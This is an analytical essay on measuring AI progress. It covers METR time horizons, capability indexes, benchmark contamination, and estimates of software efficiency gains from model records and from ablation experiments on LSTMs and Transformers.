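METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids one of these problems by getting its difficulty ratings from people. It asks how long a skilled person takes to complete each task, then estimates the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. The equation looks much like the one for the ECI:

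probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR only has to estimate h and β, and can do so for each model separately, because the difficulty of the tasks doesn't depend on how other models did.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. That doesn't mean it could do any 12-hour job, and the estimate is a poor guide to its reliability on shorter ones. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. If β were 0.6, it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to someone who needs dependable work.

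According to METR (2026), the first version of the measure, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is a factor of about 3.3 a year. There were already hints of faster growth. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach around 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

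She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that few were left to show where it began to fail. The data were also worst for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

### How much the modelling matters

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. By then its suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families. No task was longer than 30 hours, and a model usually attempted each one eight times.

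| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the fitting procedure | down by up to 20% |
| Using other curves for the success rate | down by up to 35% |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | down by 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | down by perhaps 30%, possibly by anything from 0 to 60% |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 in either direction |

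Fitting a logistic curve to a model's results can give a strictly better performance a shorter 50% time horizon. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it cross the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

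Errors in task lengths also tend to make the best models look more capable than they are. Different people take very different amounts of time on the same task, and 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of its "true" length. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many that someone happened to do slowly, so success on them overstates a model's ability.

These corrections matter a lot for judging whether a model can do a day's work by itself, but less for measuring the rate of progress. If horizons double every four months, cutting a model's horizon by 35% is the same as moving it back by about two and a half months. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling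 time never moved by more than 10%, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis could not test one possible bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons grew faster than the data suggest.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

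In METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original and tasks that would take people far longer.

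Changing a suite's tasks makes the new trend harder to compare with the old one. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included, and warned that the two versions' growth rates were not directly comparable over the whole period.

The November update also has the clearest evidence that the horizon does not apply to every kind of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where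 success is poorly defined and may take months to show.

Tests on ordinary work support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with figures that AI companies reported for their own internal work. His horizons were inferred from each model's ECI score rather than measured. At an 80% success rate, they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may arise because the formula for converting ECI scores to horizons no longer holds. Even if that explained half the gap on a logarithmic scale, the inferred horizons would still be about six times as long as the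 companies' figures.

### Whether capability has a vertical axis

The ECI and the time horizon give very different pictures of the same models. Ho and colleagues found that one could convert the first into the second fairly accurately:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

If C rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year. On a graph with a linear vertical axis, capability rises in a straight line while the horizon curves steeply upwards. If hours of human work were the true scale of capability, the step from five hours to 12 between two releases of Claude Opus would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, or on a logarithmic scale of hours, it was a fairly large step in a long series.

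Some critics conclude that there is no good scale for general capability. Interpreting a test score takes two inferences, first from the score to the skill the test is meant to measure, and then from that skill to what people care about. Both inferences usually preserve the ranking of models, so a model that scores well above another on many programming tests is very probably the better programmer. But they don't preserve the size of the gap between models. A program that makes bank transfers is nearly worthless at 90% reliability, so almost all of its value comes from the last few percentage points. For a program that looks for new antibiotics, the improvement from 0% to 1% might matter most.

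The ECI's equal intervals depend on the assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve as ability rises. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The benchmarks also depend on the models, because designers write them to separate the models of their day. If new benchmarks came to cover wider or narrower ranges of ability, this would look like a change in the pace of AI progress, and only the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape prevents that.

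I don't think anyone has a full answer to this argument.

 

The indexes are still useful. They can rank models that have no test in common, which raw percentages cannot do. They also predict measurements that were not used to build them. When Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion formula to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The agreement may be partly due to both measures relying on similar programming and reasoning tasks, but a number unrelated to ability would not predict time horizons.

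Compute-based measures of software progress do not always depend on how a benchmark spaces its scores. To find a compute-equivalent gain, a researcher only needs to know how much compute an old-style model needs to match a new one's score. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves that amount the same. But if nobody has trained an old-style model that large, the researcher has to extend the old curve, and a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. The further the extrapolation, the more the result depends on the choice of scale.

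### Tuning to benchmarks and leaked questions

Even a perfect scale would give misleading results if the scores were inflated. This happens most directly when test questions and answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. For example, a model might be able to get half of a test right without having seen any of the answers, but have memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It would get that fifth right, plus half of the remainder, and score 60%. If the model's ECI were based on this test alone, the inflated score would raise it by about 5 points if the test had WeirdML's slope, and by about 2 if it had ARC-AGI's. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. The index averages over many tests, so one leaked benchmark changes it by much less than this.

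Tuning to benchmarks is harder to classify. A developer may train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a test without including any of its questions. The model gets better at such problems, so the score accurately measures that skill, but it overstates how much the model has improved at everything else. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on public test tasks, and raters liked them much less than InstructGPT.

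Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, partly to reduce the effect of this selective reporting. It reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune to benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, these models' scores understate how far they are behind the best proprietary models, and estimates of catch-up progress based on those scores will be too high.

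Inflated scores don't affect the measured rate of progress if old and new models' scores are inflated equally. They make progress look faster only if newer models' scores are inflated more. That is plausible, because by the time a newer model is trained, the test has had more time to spread across the internet and developers have had more reason to train for it.

METR has published only about 15% of its tasks, which allows a partial check on whether models do well mainly because they have seen the answers. If so, their horizons should be much shorter on the private tasks. METR found that leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to a little over seven.

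METR doubts that the drop is due to contamination, though it looks that way. Almost all of it came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. On four of them, the previous version of Claude Opus succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model was also unusually good at other problems that involve optimising a program. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change one model's time horizon. This explanation seems better than contamination, though it relies partly on Anthropic's own account of its training.

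This check is limited because keeping tasks private prevents leaks but doesn't stop developers from tuning their models to similar tasks. A developer that trains its models on long, automatically graded programming problems will also improve their results on METR's private programming problems. The judgment tasks are a better test of how far such gains carry over, and so far the gains have carried over much less than one would expect from the time horizon.

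## Estimates from records of past models

A researcher can estimate the speed of software progress without training anything, using the capability scores, training compute and release dates of enough past models. Most published rates come from such records because they are cheap to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the calculation to how economists measure productivity growth, which is the growth in a country's output that remains after subtracting what extra labour and capital would explain. Software progress is likewise the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of extra compute. That remainder also includes any error in the compute figures, the scores or the assumed effect of compute.

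### Lines through the cheapest models

One method fixes a level of capability. The researcher finds the first model that reached it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the rate of progress. Since the line starts with a model that already has the capability, the method measures catch-up progress.

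In December 2025, Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score had fallen for language models released from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and the individual lines ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 60. After considering other evidence, Scher gave a best guess of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

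An earlier estimate for image recognition also depended heavily on the level of accuracy chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. A halving time of m months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/m) a year, which is about 3 for 60% accuracy and about 250,000 for 88%.

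### A scaling law with a time term

The other method uses all the models at once, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a scaling law that other researchers had found by experiment. It predicts a model's test loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it was trained on, D. They then assumed that better software makes both go further by a constant percentage each year:

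L = L₀ + a / (N × e^(gY))^α + b / (D × e^(hY))^β

L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data, and α and β determine how quickly that loss shrinks as the model and the data grow. Y is the number of years since a reference date. If g is 0.5, a model performs like one from a year earlier that was e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as large. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

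Models of different sizes from the same year show the effect of scale, and models of similar size from different years show the effect of time. The researchers collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and had enough information to use about 231 of them. All had results on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a factor of about 2.8 a year. The 90% interval in the published version runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a factor of 64 a year down to about 1.5. The data gave little reason to choose among the better forms of the paper's equation, so the published interval pools many forms, which makes it wide. The preferred form alone gave a much narrower interval, 3.3 to 11.3 months.

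The estimate covers only the main training run and only skill at predicting text, so it leaves out changes like the one from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

If the trend held throughout, software improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the physical compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues were wary of the 22,000 figure because they could not find even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. A separate calculation attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale. They estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. As a check, they also drew lines through models that matched the performance of two older ones. On those lines, the compute needed halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months. These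 rates equal gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year, which are slower than the equation's estimate.

The equation assumes that new software helps small and large models by the same factor. The researchers also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the gain depends on scale, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of why a good fit can't show which equation is right. In one formula, capability is software quality times compute, A × C. In another, it is C times the smaller of A and C. The two give the same results as long as A stays below C, so no record from those years could distinguish them. But if developers stopped adding compute while software kept improving, capability would keep rising under the first formula and eventually stop rising under the second.

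### Newer models and faster rates

Ho, Denain and colleagues replaced test loss with the capability scores behind the ECI in 2025, so their estimate includes post-training to the extent that benchmarks detect it. They used a simpler equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing only twelve models, of different sizes, that Meta had trained with the same methods in its Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. With that value of k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so software progress was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

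A small change in k changes the estimate a lot, for the same reason that a flat scaling curve inflates compute-equivalent gains. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. As a rough illustration, if compute grew fivefold a year, the figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models, the rate of software progress would be e^(0.55/k) / 5. This is about 5 for the average slope, about 3 for the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 and about 20 for the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. With a slope of 0.34, compute would explain the whole improvement and software none of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why the Llama 3.1 models gained so little from scale, and are more suspicious of the estimates based on them.

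They also tried using every model with a compute estimate. A single line fitted to all of them, ignoring release dates, has a slope of 0.22 and implies software progress of about 3× a year. That is probably too slow, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope includes some of the benefit of better software. Adding the release date to the regression raised the estimate to 20× a year, but compute and dates rose together, so there is little information for dividing the improvement between them.

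| Estimate | Models from | Stage of training | Method | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Main run | Scaling law with a time term | about 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Scores include post-training, compute mostly does not | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted average) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | As for Scher | Slope from model families | about 6 (1 to 50) |
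| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | As for Scher | Lines through the cheapest models | about 10 (2 to 400) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | As for Scher | Regression on compute and date | about 20 (7 to 40) |
| Ho's review | Recent models | All training, including post-training | Judgement based on the literature | about 10 (2 to 50) |

The ranges for the line-drawing method show the spread between individual lines, while Ho's is the range he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value. He published it in February 2026 and said his answer might change from day to day.

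The newer estimates are higher than the one from 2024, but this is weak evidence that progress sped up. The newer estimates use different scores and include some of the benefit of post-training, and Scher's estimate covers only catch-up progress.

Policy papers have drawn on different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, from the 2024 paper. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year. It considers what happens to rules that rely on monitoring large computing clusters when a dangerous model no longer needs one. If such a model took 10^26 FLOP today, a thousandth of that would be enough in a little over six years at 3 times a year, or about 20 months at 60 times a year.

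### A fivefold difference in one month

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. GPT-5 performed about as well and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models falls by a factor of five in one month. Over twelve months that makes 5^12, or about 244 million. Had the same two models come out six months apart, the rate would have been 25 a year, and with a gap of a year it would have been 5.

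The two companies had different methods all along, and the one that used less compute happened to release its model later, so software did not become five times more efficient that month. If Grok 4 had come second, the pair would not have affected the line, because Grok 4 would not have set a record for low compute. The estimation method therefore counts a difference between companies as progress only when the less efficient model comes first, which biases the result upwards.

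Scher's rate of 30,000 comes from a similar case. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which seems to have used much less compute. Grok 3 explains only part of the rate, since the line still falls by a factor of over 3,000 a year without it. When Scher dropped both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from Meta, his weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which makes the median the safer of his two results.

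### When better developers use more compute, or less

The scaling law with a time term assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ, and that they know something about the quality of their own methods when they decide how large a model to train.

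Researchers can underestimate software progress if developers with more compute also have better software. In an invented example, compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold, so effective compute grows fiftyfold. In a given year, one developer has ten times as much compute as a rival and software that is twice as good, so its effective compute is 20 times the rival's. A researcher who assumes that their software is equal will attribute the whole gap in performance to the tenfold difference in compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute. Growth in compute then seems to explain most of the improvement from year to year, and the researcher estimates that software improves fourfold a year instead of tenfold.

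Now suppose the better developer uses a tenth of its rival's compute. The rival's effective compute is only five times as large, so extra compute seems less useful than it is. The researcher has to attribute more of the yearly improvement to software and estimates software progress at about 54 times a year.

The bias is therefore downwards if better developers use more compute and upwards if they use less. Whitfill considers both plausible. A company that is good at designing algorithms is probably also good at collecting huge amounts of data. But a company with much better methods may lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker competitor spends heavily to keep up. Grok 4 and GPT-5 look more like this second case.

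To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill took the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and simulated the models' results. In the simulation, better software made data 45% more effective each year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the quality of a developer's software had a correlation of +0.5 with the size of its dataset, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers' software differs in a given year, which Whitfill had to assume.

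Some evidence suggests that selection makes the estimated rate of progress too high. In experiments that held methods fixed, other researchers estimated β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37. At that value, ten times as much data removes 57% of the loss due to limited data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04 from their records, at which ten times as much data removes only 9%. If selection caused the whole difference, their estimate of the rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and software would improve by about 13% a year.

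Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a correction that large is probably too much. The 2024 paper attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data. It also usually set L₀ to zero, which alone would lower β because total loss falls by a smaller proportion than the avoidable part. But this choice would also lower the measured effect of time, and the rate of progress depends on the ratio of the two. When the researchers put L₀ back, they found about the same halving time.

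But the assumption of equal software is clearly false. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress, compares three families of models that used no distillation. Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, used to reach the same HellaSwag scores, so an estimate based on these families alone would show software getting worse over those two years.

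More records of the same kind won't remove the bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where something unrelated to a developer's software changed how much compute the developer used. A late delivery of chips might be one such case.

### Compute figures that developers do not publish

For many of the leading models, the compute figure is a guess. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly from comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its range runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nine. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative". Its figure for Grok 4 relies largely on public statements by xAI, which it describes as often vague.

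Errors in compute estimates matter most in short records. If the estimate for one of two models is wrong by a factor of 3, and the models are five years apart, the annual rate calculated from them is wrong by a factor of about 1.2. If they are one year apart, the rate is wrong by a factor of 3, and if they are one month apart, by a factor of about 530,000.

Errors in compute figures also tend to skew the line-drawing method in one direction. The method picks the models with the lowest compute at each level, so it is very likely to include a model whose compute has been badly underestimated. An overestimate usually has no effect, unless the model was the first to reach its level. In an early version of Scher's analysis, a couple of models with mistaken compute figures raised the result to about 200 times a year.

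Scher's data excludes models with no compute estimate, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. As a result, GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach even the lowest levels on the index. It used far more compute than those levels required, so the lines that start with it begin too high.

Even an accurate figure for training compute usually covers only the final run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. The final run was efficient partly because of that spending. The records also mostly omit compute for post-training, which Scher assumed was less than a tenth of the main run's for nearly all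 of his models.

Reasoning models shift some compute from training to answering, where these methods don't count it. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which suggests that the training compute needed for a given score falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it was more expensive to use.

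### Whether to count the larger model

Distillation makes efficiency gains harder still to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a language model from Google, and took about 3% as much compute to train. If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But DistilBERT's training method required BERT, so anyone starting from nothing would have needed 103 units to get a slightly worse model. If ten small models had been distilled from one BERT, each would have taken 13 units, including a tenth of BERT's compute, for a gain of nearly eightfold.

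The right figure depends on the question. A company that can already use the larger model needs only the 3 units, so Scher includes distilled models when he measures catch-up progress. He reasons that future developers will also have existing models to learn from. This assumes that they will have access, which a leading company can deny its competitors. Ho, Denain and colleagues were more interested in the frontier, where the 3-unit figure is misleading, so they left distilled models out.

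Researchers can't easily tell which models to leave out. Developers often don't say whether they used distillation, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think that even o3, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2025, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many recent models also learned from text that other models wrote, which raises a milder form of the same problem. When the researchers put the known distilled models back in, their estimate hardly changed, at about 5 times a year. This is only slightly reassuring, because both estimates may include models whose distillation nobody disclosed.

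Distillation may partly explain why companies with little compute stay so close to the leaders. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If training runs differed by the same factor of ten, catching up in four months would imply software progress of 1,000 times a year. This isn't a serious estimate, because total spending is a poor guide to the size of one training run, but it shows how fast catch-up can look when followers can learn from the leaders' models.

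### The case for several times a year

Ho concedes nearly all of these objections, including Whitfill's, which he calls potentially devastating for his own paper. He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, partly because different approaches all give fast rates, which he doubts is a coincidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates for recent models use many of the same models and compute figures and so share many of the same errors. The 2024 paper is more independent, because it uses older models and a different measure of performance, and it gave the lowest central estimate.

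Comparing two models that are far apart in time avoids some of the problems. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, they took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. OpenAI's models without reasoning show roughly how MMLU scores rise with compute. Based on that trend, GPT-3 would have needed roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much compute to match gpt-oss-20b, which implies that training became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year over the five years.

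The two models used their compute very differently. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every word, whereas gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI. With the same compute, the newer model could therefore process nearly 50 times as much text.

Some errors in this comparison work in opposite directions. OpenAI's methods improved from one GPT model to the next, so the curve that stands in for GPT-3's methods is too steep, and the true gain could be larger. But gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, may have learned from larger models, and was trained after MMLU questions had been on the internet for years. These all make the gain look larger than it would be for a new frontier model. Still, at Whitfill's most pessimistic rate of 13% a year, software would have improved less than twofold since GPT-3, which seems too little to explain the difference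 between these two models.

Byrnes, who is much more sceptical of fast rates, gives a comparison that points to the lower end of Ho's range. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of roughly 100 for software improvements, including better data, over seven years, or a little under 2 times a year.

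Rates at the upper end are plausible only if the total gains they imply over several years are plausible too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient between them. Ho himself finds that hard to believe, given the changes in their design. At 3 times a year, the total would be about 700. Better training data and methods that save more compute at larger scales could explain part of a larger total, but the records contain too little information to show how much either contributed.

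## Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

Researchers can get some of the missing information by training models themselves. In an ablation, they replace one part of a working system with its older version and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. If the original reaches a certain test loss with 10^15 FLOP and the altered model needs 2 × 10^15 FLOP to reach the same loss, the newer part has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at that level of loss.

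Ablations provide a comparison that records of past models can't. Researchers choose the methods and the compute for each run, so Whitfill's objection that better developers may choose larger or smaller training runs than others doesn't apply. The researchers also know exactly how much compute each run used. But ablations are expensive, so published ones mostly use very small models.

### Small gains from most changes

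In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 scaling-law paper had found in its records. They built a modern Transformer and a "Retro" version with four older components: the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, the method of keeping signals at a stable size, the way of marking each word's position, and the schedule for making smaller adjustments as training goes on. They also trained an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at earlier words directly.

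The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The researchers trained them all on the same web text and put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate. To give the LSTM a fair chance, they also removed a safeguard that LSTMs of the time usually had against memorising their small datasets. This lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

The modern Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP. At that loss, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and the Retro Transformer was 4.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, so the four newer components together improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.3. Multiplying their separate gains would give a factor of 3.5, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). The parts of each design probably work best together, so putting a single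 old part in a modern model hurts it more than the old part alone would explain. Multiplying the results of separate ablations is therefore likely to overestimate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for some changes they had not tested. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into the pieces a model reads. Multiplying these together with the factor of 6.3 gives about 60, far less than 22,000.

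### A gap that widens with compute

The researchers then compared the designs at different sizes. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which the Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain changes with the amount of training compute. The gains from newer components inside the Transformer hardly changed with scale.

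A small difference in slope is enough to produce this. The researchers fitted each design with a curve of the form

avoidable loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and avoidable loss is the loss minus 1.9, their estimate for a perfect model. The Transformer had a b of about 0.094, so ten times as much compute removes roughly 19% of its avoidable loss. The two measured gains imply a b of about 0.066 for the LSTM, at which ten times as much compute removes roughly 14%. To keep up, the LSTM has to make good a slightly larger shortfall at every step, using compute from which it benefits less. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives

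gain = k × C^(b_new / b_old − 1)

where k is a constant. With these slopes, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute.

The other large scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into model size. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it by experiment. The two methods do about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one has a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and of nearly 10 at the compute they assign to 2025.

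Extending all the curves to that point, close to 10^23 FLOP, gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total.

For 2012 to 2023, the period of the 2024 paper, the same accounting gives a 6,930-fold gain, or 2.23 times a year. The remaining factor of about 3 could come from better data or from many small innovations. The 6,930 total is still in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, but the abstract of a November 2026 revision has only the weaker claim that the work explains most of the gains.

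If this account is right, much of what looked like a stream of new software advances was the growing benefit of two ideas as compute budgets increased. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only adds compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM became ten times as large by 2025, he says, the 2024 paper's method would show a further tenfold improvement in software, even though the software had not changed since 2018.

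A commenter on his essay doubted this. The records include many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a regression should find no progress. That seems right in principle, but the commenter added that compute increased over time in those records, so the regression may not be able to separate the effect of compute from that of date.

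### How far the curves can be trusted

Ho finds the argument for scale dependence fairly persuasive, but notes that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. Reaching 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Even the 26-fold gain seems to need some extrapolation, because it implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer.

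The result is sensitive to the slope of the line used to extrapolate it. In a rough calculation, a straight line through the two measured gains, 6.3 and 26, on a graph with logarithmic axes reaches about 14,000 at 10^23 FLOP. A line a quarter less steep would reach 2,000, and one a quarter steeper would reach 94,000. The three lines would be hard to tell apart at the sizes the researchers could train.

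Kaplan and colleagues got the balance between model size and data wrong, partly because they extrapolated from models that were too small. The Chinchilla paper later corrected the error. Another group has now used small models to estimate how scale affects efficiency, and its estimate could also be wrong for that reason.

Old methods may also look worse than they are because fewer people have worked on scaling them. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They mention a similar case in which researchers long thought a simple optimisation procedure was much worse than Adam, the standard one, for training Transformers. A later study found that the right settings removed most of the difference. If somebody found equally good settings for large LSTMs, the extrapolated gain would shrink.

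Directly testing a 20,000-fold gain at 10^23 FLOP would require training an LSTM with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Runs of 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP would cost far less and could show whether the two curves keep moving apart.

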